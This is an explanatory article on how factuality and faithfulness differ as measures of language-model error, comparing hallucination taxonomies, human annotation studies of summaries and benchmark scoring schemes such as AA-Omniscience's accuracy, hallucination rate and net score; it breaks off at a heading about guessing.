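# Factuality and Faithfulness as Separate Measures of Language-Model Error, and How to Choose a Model for Question Answering or Summarisation

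## Factuality and faithfulness defined

A language model's statement is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if the text supplied with the request supports it. Checking factuality requires evidence about the world, such as an encyclopaedia or an official record, while checking faithfulness requires only the supplied text. A statement can pass one check and fail the other, so a model's score on one does not measure the other. Researchers and companies often call both kinds of failure "hallucination", but their definitions of the word differ.

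### Where a model's statements come from

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across an enormous body of text. In the process, the model learns grammar and a large amount of information about the world. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe the result as a completion machine, able to continue a text but not yet fitted to answering requests. Developers close part of that gap with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. Many then also train the model on human preferences between responses. Pretraining does not directly optimise for truth. As Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, next-token prediction favours plausible text, and later training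 has to steer the model towards accuracy.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from training, without a document or a search tool. This knowledge has gaps, chiefly facts that occur rarely in the training text and events that happened after the training data ends. In closed-book question answering, the model gets only a question and relies on parametric knowledge alone. In a grounded task, the model also gets a source, which is a document or a set of passages, and should base its output on it. Summarisation is the standard case. Retrieval-augmented generation turns an open question into a grounded task. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to the request and gives them to the model as its source, which the user may never see. Factuality applies to any claim about the world, while faithfulness in the plain sense applies only where there is a source.

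A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by writing that it does not know. An abstention makes no claim about the subject, so it is neither false nor unsupported, and each scoring scheme needs a rule for scoring abstentions. Because people can check only a limited number of outputs, large evaluations usually use a judge model, which is a language model or trained classifier that grades another model's output. Judging faithfulness is close to testing whether a text entails a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is true.

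### One bridge, four summaries

Suppose a travel article contains this sentence: "The Golden Gate Bridge, which links San Francisco with Marin County, opened in 1936." The bridge actually opened on 27 May 1937. A user asks a model to summarise the article, and the summary contains one of the sentences below.

| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the article? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
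| The bridge opened in 1936. | Yes | No |
| The bridge opened in 1937. | No | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1938. | No | No |
| The bridge links San Francisco with Marin County. | Yes | Yes |

The sentence with 1936 accurately reports a source that has the wrong date. The sentence with 1937 gives the right date, but a faithfulness check marks it as an error because it contradicts the source. A disagreement between the source and the model's parametric knowledge is called a knowledge conflict. Neither a factuality check nor a faithfulness check shows how the model arrived at its sentence. It may have produced 1937 because the right date appears many times in its training data, or because it garbled a digit.

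*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same four-way chart with a news item that gives the title of a Taylor Swift album as *1988 (Taylor's Version)*, when the album is *1989*. It calls the two properties source faithfulness and world factuality. Its example of a summary that passes both checks leaves out the album's title, just as the last bridge sentence leaves out the year. Both checks are limited in this way because they test only what a response contains and don't penalise omissions.

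Wording also affects the verdict. "According to the article, the bridge opened in 1936" is both faithful and true, because it is a claim about what the article says. "The article gives 1936, but the bridge opened in 1937" makes two claims, and the second is true but not supported by the article. The full sentence is arguably the most useful thing a model could write here, but a strict faithfulness score would still mark it down. Because one response can contain both supported and unsupported claims, every benchmark needs a rule for combining verdicts. In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues at Google for long answers based on a supplied document, one unsupported claim fails the whole response.

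A summary can also include information that the source doesn't mention. If the summary adds that the bridge's longest span measures 4,200 feet, the addition is true, but the article neither supports nor contradicts it. Much of the disagreement over terms concerns sentences like this.

### Competing vocabularies

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" narrowly, for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation research later introduced the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which are still widely used, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as content that contradicts the source,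 and an extrinsic one as content that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Both labels describe how a sentence relates to the source, so a true sentence can receive either one. The correct year, 1937, is an intrinsic hallucination, and the correct span is an extrinsic one. Ji and colleagues add that whether "factuality" and "faithfulness" mean the same thing depends on what a study treats as fact. They do in some summarisation papers, which treat the source document as fact.

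Once people began putting questions to models with no source at all, a vocabulary built around sources no longer covered many of the errors they met. Huang and colleagues responded with a taxonomy of two branches. Factuality hallucination covers output that contradicts established facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. It also covers output that nobody can verify, such as the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" through the building of the Eiffel Tower. Under faithfulness hallucination they put three kinds of inconsistency:

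- Context inconsistency is close to the older sense. A passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary moves it to mountain ranges.
- Instruction inconsistency is a response that departs from what the user asked for.
- Logical inconsistency is a response at odds with itself, e.g., a solution to an equation that correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

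Huang and colleagues also use "extrinsic" differently. Their fuller definition covers content that cannot be verified against either the source or external knowledge bases. The 4,200-foot span is extrinsic under Ji's definition but not under Huang's, because an encyclopaedia confirms it.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, that this taxonomy conflates hallucination with factuality. They say that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas a hallucination is output that is inconsistent with either the model's input (intrinsic) or its training data (extrinsic). In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. That answer is out of date by December 2024 but agrees with the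 training data, so they count it as a factuality failure and not a hallucination. In another example, a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They classify this true answer as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues make this split because the remedies differ. Abstaining when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply facts that an outdated model lacks. Outsiders can seldom inspect training data, so Bang and colleagues ask about material in Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and about things that do not exist, where the right response is to abstain. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey that also uses training data as the standard, applies a nearly opposite label,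 calling a true statement a *factual* hallucination if no training example supports it.

Google's researchers call both properties factuality. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish factuality "with respect to given context" from factuality with respect to external sources and world knowledge. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) apply the term to four tests, which cover questions about images, closed-book questions, questions with a search tool, and grounded answers. They average the four results into a single "FACTS Score", but acknowledge that a model good at summarising a document may struggle to answer from memory, and recommend analysing the tests separately. In the grounded test, a model must not draw on outside knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document, so a summary with 1936 would count as accurate and one with 1937 as inaccurate. Vectara, which sells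 retrieval-augmented generation software, similarly uses a detection model to score how well a source supports a response, and labels high-scoring responses "factual" and the rest "hallucinated".

Liu and colleagues offer a way to translate between these schemes. They argue that every definition assumes a reference world *W*, which is whatever counts as true for the task, and a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. Together these define a truth function *T*(*x*, *c*) that assigns true, false or unknown to each claim *c* in the response to an input *x*. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. With the travel article as *W*, and a policy that lets it override everything else, 1936 is true, 1937 is false and the span is unknown. With the real world as *W*, the values for the same output are false, true and true.

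This scheme labels an unsupported addition as unknown, so its formal definition does not count the addition as a hallucination, although summarisation researchers would call it a clear case of extrinsic hallucination. Liu and colleagues also concede that open questions have no complete reference world. In practice, a factuality score measures agreement with a bounded reference, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia.

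Applying the published definitions to three of the bridge sentences gives these labels:

| Scheme | "Opened in 1936" (false, in the article) | "Opened in 1937" (true, contradicts the article) | "Longest span 4,200 feet" (true, not in the article) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | No hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues | Factuality hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination | Probably faithfulness hallucination |
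| Bang and colleagues | Factual error, no hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Accurate | Not accurate | Not accurate |
| Vectara | Factual | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Liu and colleagues, article as reference | No hallucination | Hallucination | Unknown, no hallucination |

The last column can mislead readers who compare papers. Bang and colleagues present their categories as a return to those of Ji, but they classify text as intrinsic when the input does not support it, while Ji's survey classifies such text as extrinsic.

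Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the term for wrong answers that a model gives without expressing doubt. If the date is wrong, "the bridge opened in 1938" would qualify, while "I am not sure, but maybe 1938" would be classed with abstentions as expressed uncertainty. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

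### Whether a true addition is an error

The choice of terms determines whether a model loses marks for the 4,200-foot span. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, since human writers also draw on background knowledge. Ji and colleagues agree that such additions can make a text more informative, but report that most of the literature treats them with caution because they can't be checked against the source.

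Tolerance for unsupported content varies with the task. Ji and colleagues consider it very low for summaries and for text written from data tables, and higher for open-ended conversation, where a reply should also be engaging. In their paper on *HAD*, a set of models for detecting hallucinations, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) define unsupported content as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to the given context.

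Whether a model should correct an error in its source depends on what the user needs. A historian studying how journalists wrote about the bridge needs the date the article gave, while someone planning an anniversary needs the real one. A tool that summarises patient records or contracts should normally reproduce their mistakes, because correcting one without flagging it hides a discrepancy that somebody ought to see. A visitor whose question a retrieval system answers from old web pages probably needs the current facts. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures. Without knowing the reference and the conflict policy, a buyer cannot tell whether the improved model corrects more errors in its sources or repeats them more reliably.

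### Whether disobedience is unfaithfulness

Huang and colleagues illustrate instruction inconsistency with a request to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, to which the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true and contradicts no document, but they class it as unfaithful because models increasingly serve users directly, so consistency with the user's instructions matters as well as consistency with their documents. They exclude deviations that serve safety guidelines. Xu and colleagues extend the category to the wrong format, length or tone, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* defines a faithfulness hallucination as a failure to follow the user's instructions or constraints.

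The user's instructions often determine whether the model must stick to a source. The prompts in FACTS Grounding restrict the model to the document provided, so an answer with 1937 would both disobey the user and depart from the source. If the user had written "correct any mistakes you find", the same answer would follow the instructions.

For comparing models, though, there is a stronger case for measuring source support and instruction-following separately. A response can follow every formatting instruction but contain invented content, or stay close to the document without answering the question, and a merged score does not show which happened. They also require different checks, since support is checked by comparing each claim with the source, while an instruction such as "exactly three bullet points" is checked by counting. Liu and colleagues separate them on conceptual grounds, because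 a system can represent the facts correctly and still fail to follow the goal.

Training can also improve one of the two while worsening the other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Dancing in Chains* that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on instruction-following data made it less faithful to a given context. Vicuna-7B, which had already been instruction-tuned, became worse at following instructions after further training on grounded tasks. Both models are small by present standards, and the trade-off may well differ in size in current ones. Where such a trade-off exists, a combined score can stay level while one of its components falls.

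Jacovi and colleagues use judge models to decide separately whether a response addresses the request and whether the document supports it. They include the first test because a model can easily stay faithful by being evasive. For example, a user asks for the main reasons behind a fall in revenue, and the model answers, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports every word, but the answer is useless. Responses that fail the first test count as inaccurate in the final score, which therefore partly measures whether the model did what the user asked. The unadjusted score, calculated before any responses are disqualified, measures only whether the source supports the response.

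## What human readers find when they check text for both

Several research groups have asked people to check the same model outputs against both the source and real-world facts. Readers usually mark whatever the source does not support, then decide whether it is true. About 3% to 50% of the marked material is true, depending on the model, the task and whether the researchers counted whole sentences or single details.

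### One-sentence summaries of BBC articles

The 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues is dated, because its systems predate today's chat models and researchers had to train each one specifically for the task. The task came from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the single sentence that a journalist wrote to introduce it. A system has to produce that sentence from the rest of the article. It can't do this well by copying a sentence, so it has to reword the content.

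The study compared four systems. PTGEN was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article, and TConvS2S was a convolutional network that also received information about the article's topic. TranS2S used the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and learned the task from scratch. BertS2S had a similar design but started from BERT, a pretrained model. The researchers dropped a fifth system, built on an early GPT model, after it scored badly on automatic measures.

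For 500 articles, three annotators read each of the four system summaries and the journalist's sentence. They highlighted every span that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They did not mark paraphrases or reasonable inferences. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each system summary with a marked span was true as a whole. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged it true.

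One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. TranS2S described his rival Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error. The GPT-based system correctly added that the election was in 2016, a date that was in the journalist's sentence but not in the article. But it also called Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin", which made its summary false.

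The results, as percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer, were as follows.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Fully supported | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 7.8 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | Not checked |

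Roughly three quarters of the system summaries went beyond their article, and few of those were true. The true share was about 3% for PTGEN and 11% for BertS2S (the last column divided by the "either kind" column). Maynez and colleagues attribute BertS2S's lead to background knowledge from pretraining. The four systems rank in the same order whether one counts only supported summaries or also counts unsupported ones that are true, but counting both shrinks the gap between PTGEN and TConvS2S from 3.2 points to 0.4.

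The journalists' sentences were supported by the article text no more often than any system's, and less often than those of two systems. The journalists had written introductions, which often contain facts that the body of the article doesn't repeat. If the training articles resembled the sample, about three in four of the summaries that the systems learned from contained information missing from the text they were meant to summarise.

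Annotators agreed well on both measures, but more on whether text was true than on whether the source supported it. Their Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67 to 0.73 when they labelled each word as supported, intrinsic or extrinsic, and 0.88 to 0.91 when they judged truth. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because giving one verdict on a short sentence leaves less to disagree about than choosing among three labels for each word.

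Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' sentences were true, and they counted every fully supported summary as true without checking it. Their figures therefore can't be used to find summaries that repeat a mistake in the article, such as the 1936 opening date in the bridge example.

### Counting details instead of sentences

A single verdict on a whole summary doesn't show which details are true and which are false. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided this problem by labelling individual entities (names, places, dates and numbers). They extracted 2,838 entities from 800 XSum summaries by BART, a pretrained model that was then among the best. The source articles supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and false, and 55 distorted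 something in the source.

About half of the unsupported entities were true, compared with a tenth or less of the unsupported summaries in the earlier study. (Cao and colleagues say "more than half", which holds only without the 55 distortions.) BART was a different model, but the unit of counting also matters a great deal. If a summary adds two details, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time. The rule for doubtful cases instead lowered the share of true entities, because annotators counted an entity as false when they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

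Two of the paper's authors and three graduate students annotated the text, reaching a kappa of 0.809 on a subset of 800 entities. Their method can miss errors, as one of their own examples shows. BART wrote that "Oscar-winning actress Keira Knightley" had married a British musician in France. Cao and colleagues call this a factual hallucination because the groom's nationality and the country are both correct. But the sentence is false, because Knightley had been nominated for an Oscar and had not won one.

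The proportion differs again in question answering. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data, and summarised news. Annotators marked 14,289 spans that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. They also flagged those that might still be true, which were 29% of the marked spans in question answering, 10% in business descriptions and 8% in news summaries. Judging that a span might be true takes less evidence than Cao and colleagues required, so these shares are more likely to be too high than too low.

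### Errors that annotators missed

Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on individual spans, but both could have missed the same errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels with a refined set and reports 1,546 cases where they differ. In 676 of those, the original annotators had marked nothing. The refined set adds 3,540 spans, of which 39% are generalisations that the source doesn't support and 8% bring in the model's prior knowledge.

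A recheck of the summarisation dataset DeFacto had a similar result. Annotators had labelled 500 of its summaries consistent with their sources, but *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports errors in 128 of them. In the recheck, a language model proposed possible errors and people accepted or rejected each one. Unaided readers probably undercount unsupported content because they have to notice that a claim is missing from the source, and they have little reason to check a claim that seems plausible.

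### Benign and questionable additions

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tried to build disagreement into the labels. The benchmark comes largely from Vectara, and contains 660 summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans and chose among three labels:

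- *Unwanted* covers clear hallucinations that contradict the passage, or that are neither supported by it nor true.
- *Benign* covers clear hallucinations that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or welcome them.
- *Questionable* covers cases where the verdict may depend on whom one asks.

Each summary takes the worst label given to any of its spans. Some models' error rates depend heavily on how many of the labels count as errors, as these percentages show.

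| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 | 62.3 | 83.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.9 | 78.7 | 85.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads Mistral-7B by 20 points if only unwanted content counts as an error, but by less than two points if all unsupported content does. For about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the worst label was "benign". GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo swap first and second place between the two measures, but each model has at most 66 summaries, so the gap between them is only a few summaries.

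Annotators did not agree well on the middle labels. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes, but 0.58 when questionable was treated as a separate class. Both figures come from after a second round in which annotators discussed their differences. When they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. The benign label also combines two judgements, whether an addition is true and whether a reader would want it.

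The benchmark is better known for its results on automatic detectors. GPT-4-Turbo, used as a judge, had the best balanced accuracy, at 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of correct verdicts on hallucinated summaries and the share on the others, so guessing yields 50%. MiniCheck-Deberta-L, a small specialised model, had the best F1-macro, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms in each class. It scored 55%, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 44%.

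These figures are a poor guide to how detectors perform on ordinary summaries. Bao and colleagues chose passages with summaries on which five popular detectors, including GPT-4o, had disagreed, and several of those five appear in the results. They also scored benign summaries as free of hallucination, so a detector that strictly compared text with source would be marked wrong for flagging a true addition.

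### Asking a judge model both questions

A judge may accept an added claim because it is true, even when its job is to compare the summary with the source. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) tests judges on both properties, using 1,336 summaries from two earlier collections, including one by Cao and colleagues. The judge sorts each summary into one of three classes: faithful and true, unfaithful but true, or unfaithful and false. One false claim puts the whole summary in the last class.

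Like the 2020 study's scheme, this one has no class for a summary that is faithful to its source but false. If a judge marked a faithful summary wrong for repeating the source's date, 1936, instead of the true one, 1937, the study would not detect the error.

### Two labels for answers without a source

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, applied both checks to closed-book question answering. They put 827 Arabic questions to 17 models and had people label every answer for factuality and for faithfulness. They count an answer as a factuality hallucination if it contradicts verified facts or invents a fact to answer an unanswerable question. Because closed-book questions come with no source document, they define a faithfulness hallucination as an answer that misinterprets the question, which is close to what Huang and colleagues call instruction inconsistency.

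Two models can misread questions equally often and still differ widely in how often they hallucinate facts. GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, each misread six questions (0.73%), but GPT-5 hallucinated facts in 25% of its answers and Qwen3-235B in 59%. Claude Opus 4 had the second-lowest factual hallucination rate, at 33%, and misread only one more question than GPT-5, so the faithfulness label barely separates the stronger models. Noon, an Arabic model, had the highest rates of both errors, 13% for faithfulness and 85% for factuality.

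Annotators had an easier job here than in the summarisation studies, since they could compare short answers with reference answers averaging 3.4 words. But Alansari and Luqman acknowledge that the labelling may be subjective, particularly where an answer is only partly wrong or depends on cultural nuance. Some of their rules are also debatable. A wrong answer given with hesitation counts as an error, not a hallucination. A correct answer with a false detail counts as "no hallucination" and goes into a separate tally of partial hallucinations. The paper gives that tally as 0.03% for Claude Opus 4, which must mean 3%, because 0.03% of 827 answers is less than one.

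The absolute rates also reflect how Alansari and Luqman chose their questions. They kept only the 327 that had misled at least three of the same 17 models, then wrote 500 more of the kinds that had caused errors. Ordinary questions would produce lower rates. The models were given no documents, so one cannot predict from these results which of them would summarise a document faithfully.

### Does a true addition harm the reader?

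The best argument for allowing true additions to a summary is that human writers make them too. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a good sports report, which reflects an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues cite an article on asylum policy that refers only to "Mr Juncker", while BART's summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added words help readers who don't follow European politics, so counting them as an error would penalise the summary for being clearer.

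*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence for this side. The researchers compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five datasets. When automatic fact-checkers verified each claim against outside sources, the human summaries scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. On one dataset of science writing, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked only against the source, but recovered when outside evidence counted. The researchers conclude that people tend to add context on purpose while models more often fabricate it, so a source-only check penalises the better writer. However, the scores cover all the claims in a summary, so they are only indirect evidence of intent.

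But if models fabricate more of their additions than people do, that is also a good reason to hold models to a stricter rule. Niu and colleagues count even possibly true additions as hallucinations, because models often get detailed facts wrong, partly through outdated knowledge, and because retrieval systems usually instruct them to stay within the passages. Their examples are a summary that names a local officer whom the source never mentions, and a description that says a restaurant takes credit cards. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether such a detail is true. On Cao's figures, a reader who trusted every addition would be wrong about half the time.

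This objection weakens as models improve, because it concerns the false additions that come with the true ones. A second objection applies even when every addition is true. People read a summary in place of the document, so an addition can mislead them about what the document says. If a model supplies a date missing from a witness statement, a lawyer who cites the summary to show what the statement contains will misreport it, even if the date is right. The model can avoid this by adding a few words to mark the date as background.

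A benchmark can serve both the news reader and the lawyer if its annotators record support and truth separately, as RAGTruth's annotators roughly do with an extra flag. Cao and colleagues also used this distinction in training, by penalising a summariser for entities that their classifier judged false. The share of entities absent from the source fell from 42% to 37%, while the share that the classifier judged unsupported but true rose from 21% to 24%.

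## How factuality is scored

Most factuality benchmarks use short closed-book questions with settled answers, because these are easiest to grade. A judge model compares each reply with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Some benchmarks add a grade for partly correct answers. Every published score is a ratio based on the number of replies given each grade, and the choice of ratio can change how models rank.

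### Writing questions that have one answer

*Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which set the pattern for later benchmarks. One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second person answered the question independently. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers agreed and at least one reply from OpenAI's models of the time was wrong. They ended up with 4,326 questions.

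Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google later found wrong reference answers, redundant questions and an uneven mix of topics in that set. For *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a subset of 1,000 questions, they removed duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and improved the judge's instructions. Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. If 3% of the references were wrong, a model that knew every fact would score about 97%, and the best models could differ by less than those 3 points.

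FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test in Google's FACTS suite, starts from questions that many users have shown an interest in, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Popular topics make for easy questions, so Cheng and colleagues chose the least frequent topics among those that qualified. They then filtered the questions in four steps:

1. Language models removed questions without a single, short, stable answer.
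2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the rest with a search tool. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer.
3. Five open-weight models tried the questions without search, and the researchers kept those that all five got wrong.
4. Three people checked each remaining question and answer against the web, and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. They corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

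The process left 2,104 questions. The researchers required each answer to be supported by Wikipedia because they assumed that every developer trains on it. If so, a wrong answer probably means the model failed to recall something in its training data.

Because the third step keeps the test hard, a score of 60% doesn't imply that a model gets 40% of ordinary questions wrong. The second step may favour Google's own models, since a question could enter the set only if Gemini found a supported answer to it. Human checkers who fix wrong answers still can't restore the questions that Gemini discarded.

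Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, automated nearly all of this work for *AA-Omniscience*. Their software, which runs on GPT-5, turns facts from authoritative publications into questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It then checks the questions for ambiguity. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the software narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a fact about one document, not about Python. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the researchers also tried them on models from many companies.

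People only review and validate the results, so extending the set takes little human work. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the set may be biased towards GPT-5 and related models, because its wording might be closer to theirs. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries.

The original set had 6,000 questions. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, fixed others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one because it leaves out the easy questions.

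### Grading the replies

One AA-Omniscience question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a reliable source to be certain, the question counts as not attempted.

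Before each question in AA-Omniscience, the model is instructed to give only the answer. If it doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, it should say so, because that is better than a wrong answer. The benchmark therefore measures how a model behaves when encouraged to abstain, and users who ask questions without such an instruction may see more guessing.

The judge's instructions can lead to inconsistent scoring. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28. They require numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure, yet accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two names, one of them right, counts as not attempted. Such a reply gives the reader a useful lead, and the model cannot be marked wrong for it.

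Benchmark developers try to limit errors of this kind by testing their judges. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did, including GPT-5. Artificial Analysis has since moved to GPT-5.6 Luna. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues average three grades of each reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also allow a grade of "unknown" when the judge can't tell whether the reply matches the reference. When they replaced Gemini with a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. Absolute scores are less stable, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slight rise in scores across several of its benchmarks after it upgraded their judges in August.

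### From grades to scores

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. AA-Omniscience has three main measures:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0.

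Readers easily mistake the hallucination rate for the share of all answers that are wrong. To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply the hallucination rate by the share it did not get right:

wrong answers / all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The difference is large for models with high accuracy. Using the original question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. By the formula above, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate thus corresponds to fewer than two extra wrong answers per hundred questions. The extra correct answers offset these, so both models have a net score of about 43.

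Two models can also reach the same net score in very different ways. The table compares Claude Fable 5.1 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and adds Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader. All figures except the net scores are percentages.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4 | 48.3 | 79 |
| Hallucination rate | 70.0 | 4.3 | About 57 |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | 22.1 | 2.2 | About 12 |
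| Wrong answers, of those graded correct or incorrect | 24.4 | 4.4 | About 13 |
| Net score | 46.3 | 46.1 | 67 |

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answers 68.4 correctly and 0.700 × 31.6 = 22.1 wrongly, so its score is 68.4 − 22.1 = 46.3. Argon answers 48.3 correctly and 0.043 × 51.7 = 2.2 wrongly, so its score is 48.3 − 2.2 = 46.1. The scores are close, but Fable 5.1 gives about 20 more correct answers per hundred questions than Argon and about 20 more wrong ones. Someone who can check each answer might prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who will act on answers without checking them has good reason to prefer Argon.

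The decimals in the first two columns are best treated as illustrative. Fable 5.1's figures are slightly better than the 67.2% and 72.6% in the September report. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Argon's hallucination rate as 4%. The near tie in net score depends on the exact accuracies, but the gap in wrong answers does not, because a model with a hallucination rate of about 4% can't be wrong on more than about 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy.

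Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score come from the same leaderboard, for the model's highest effort setting. It gave wrong answers to about 12% of questions, which is its accuracy of 79 minus its net score of 67. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than either of the other two models, but still gives several times as many wrong answers as Argon.

The best scores have risen a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right.

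### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

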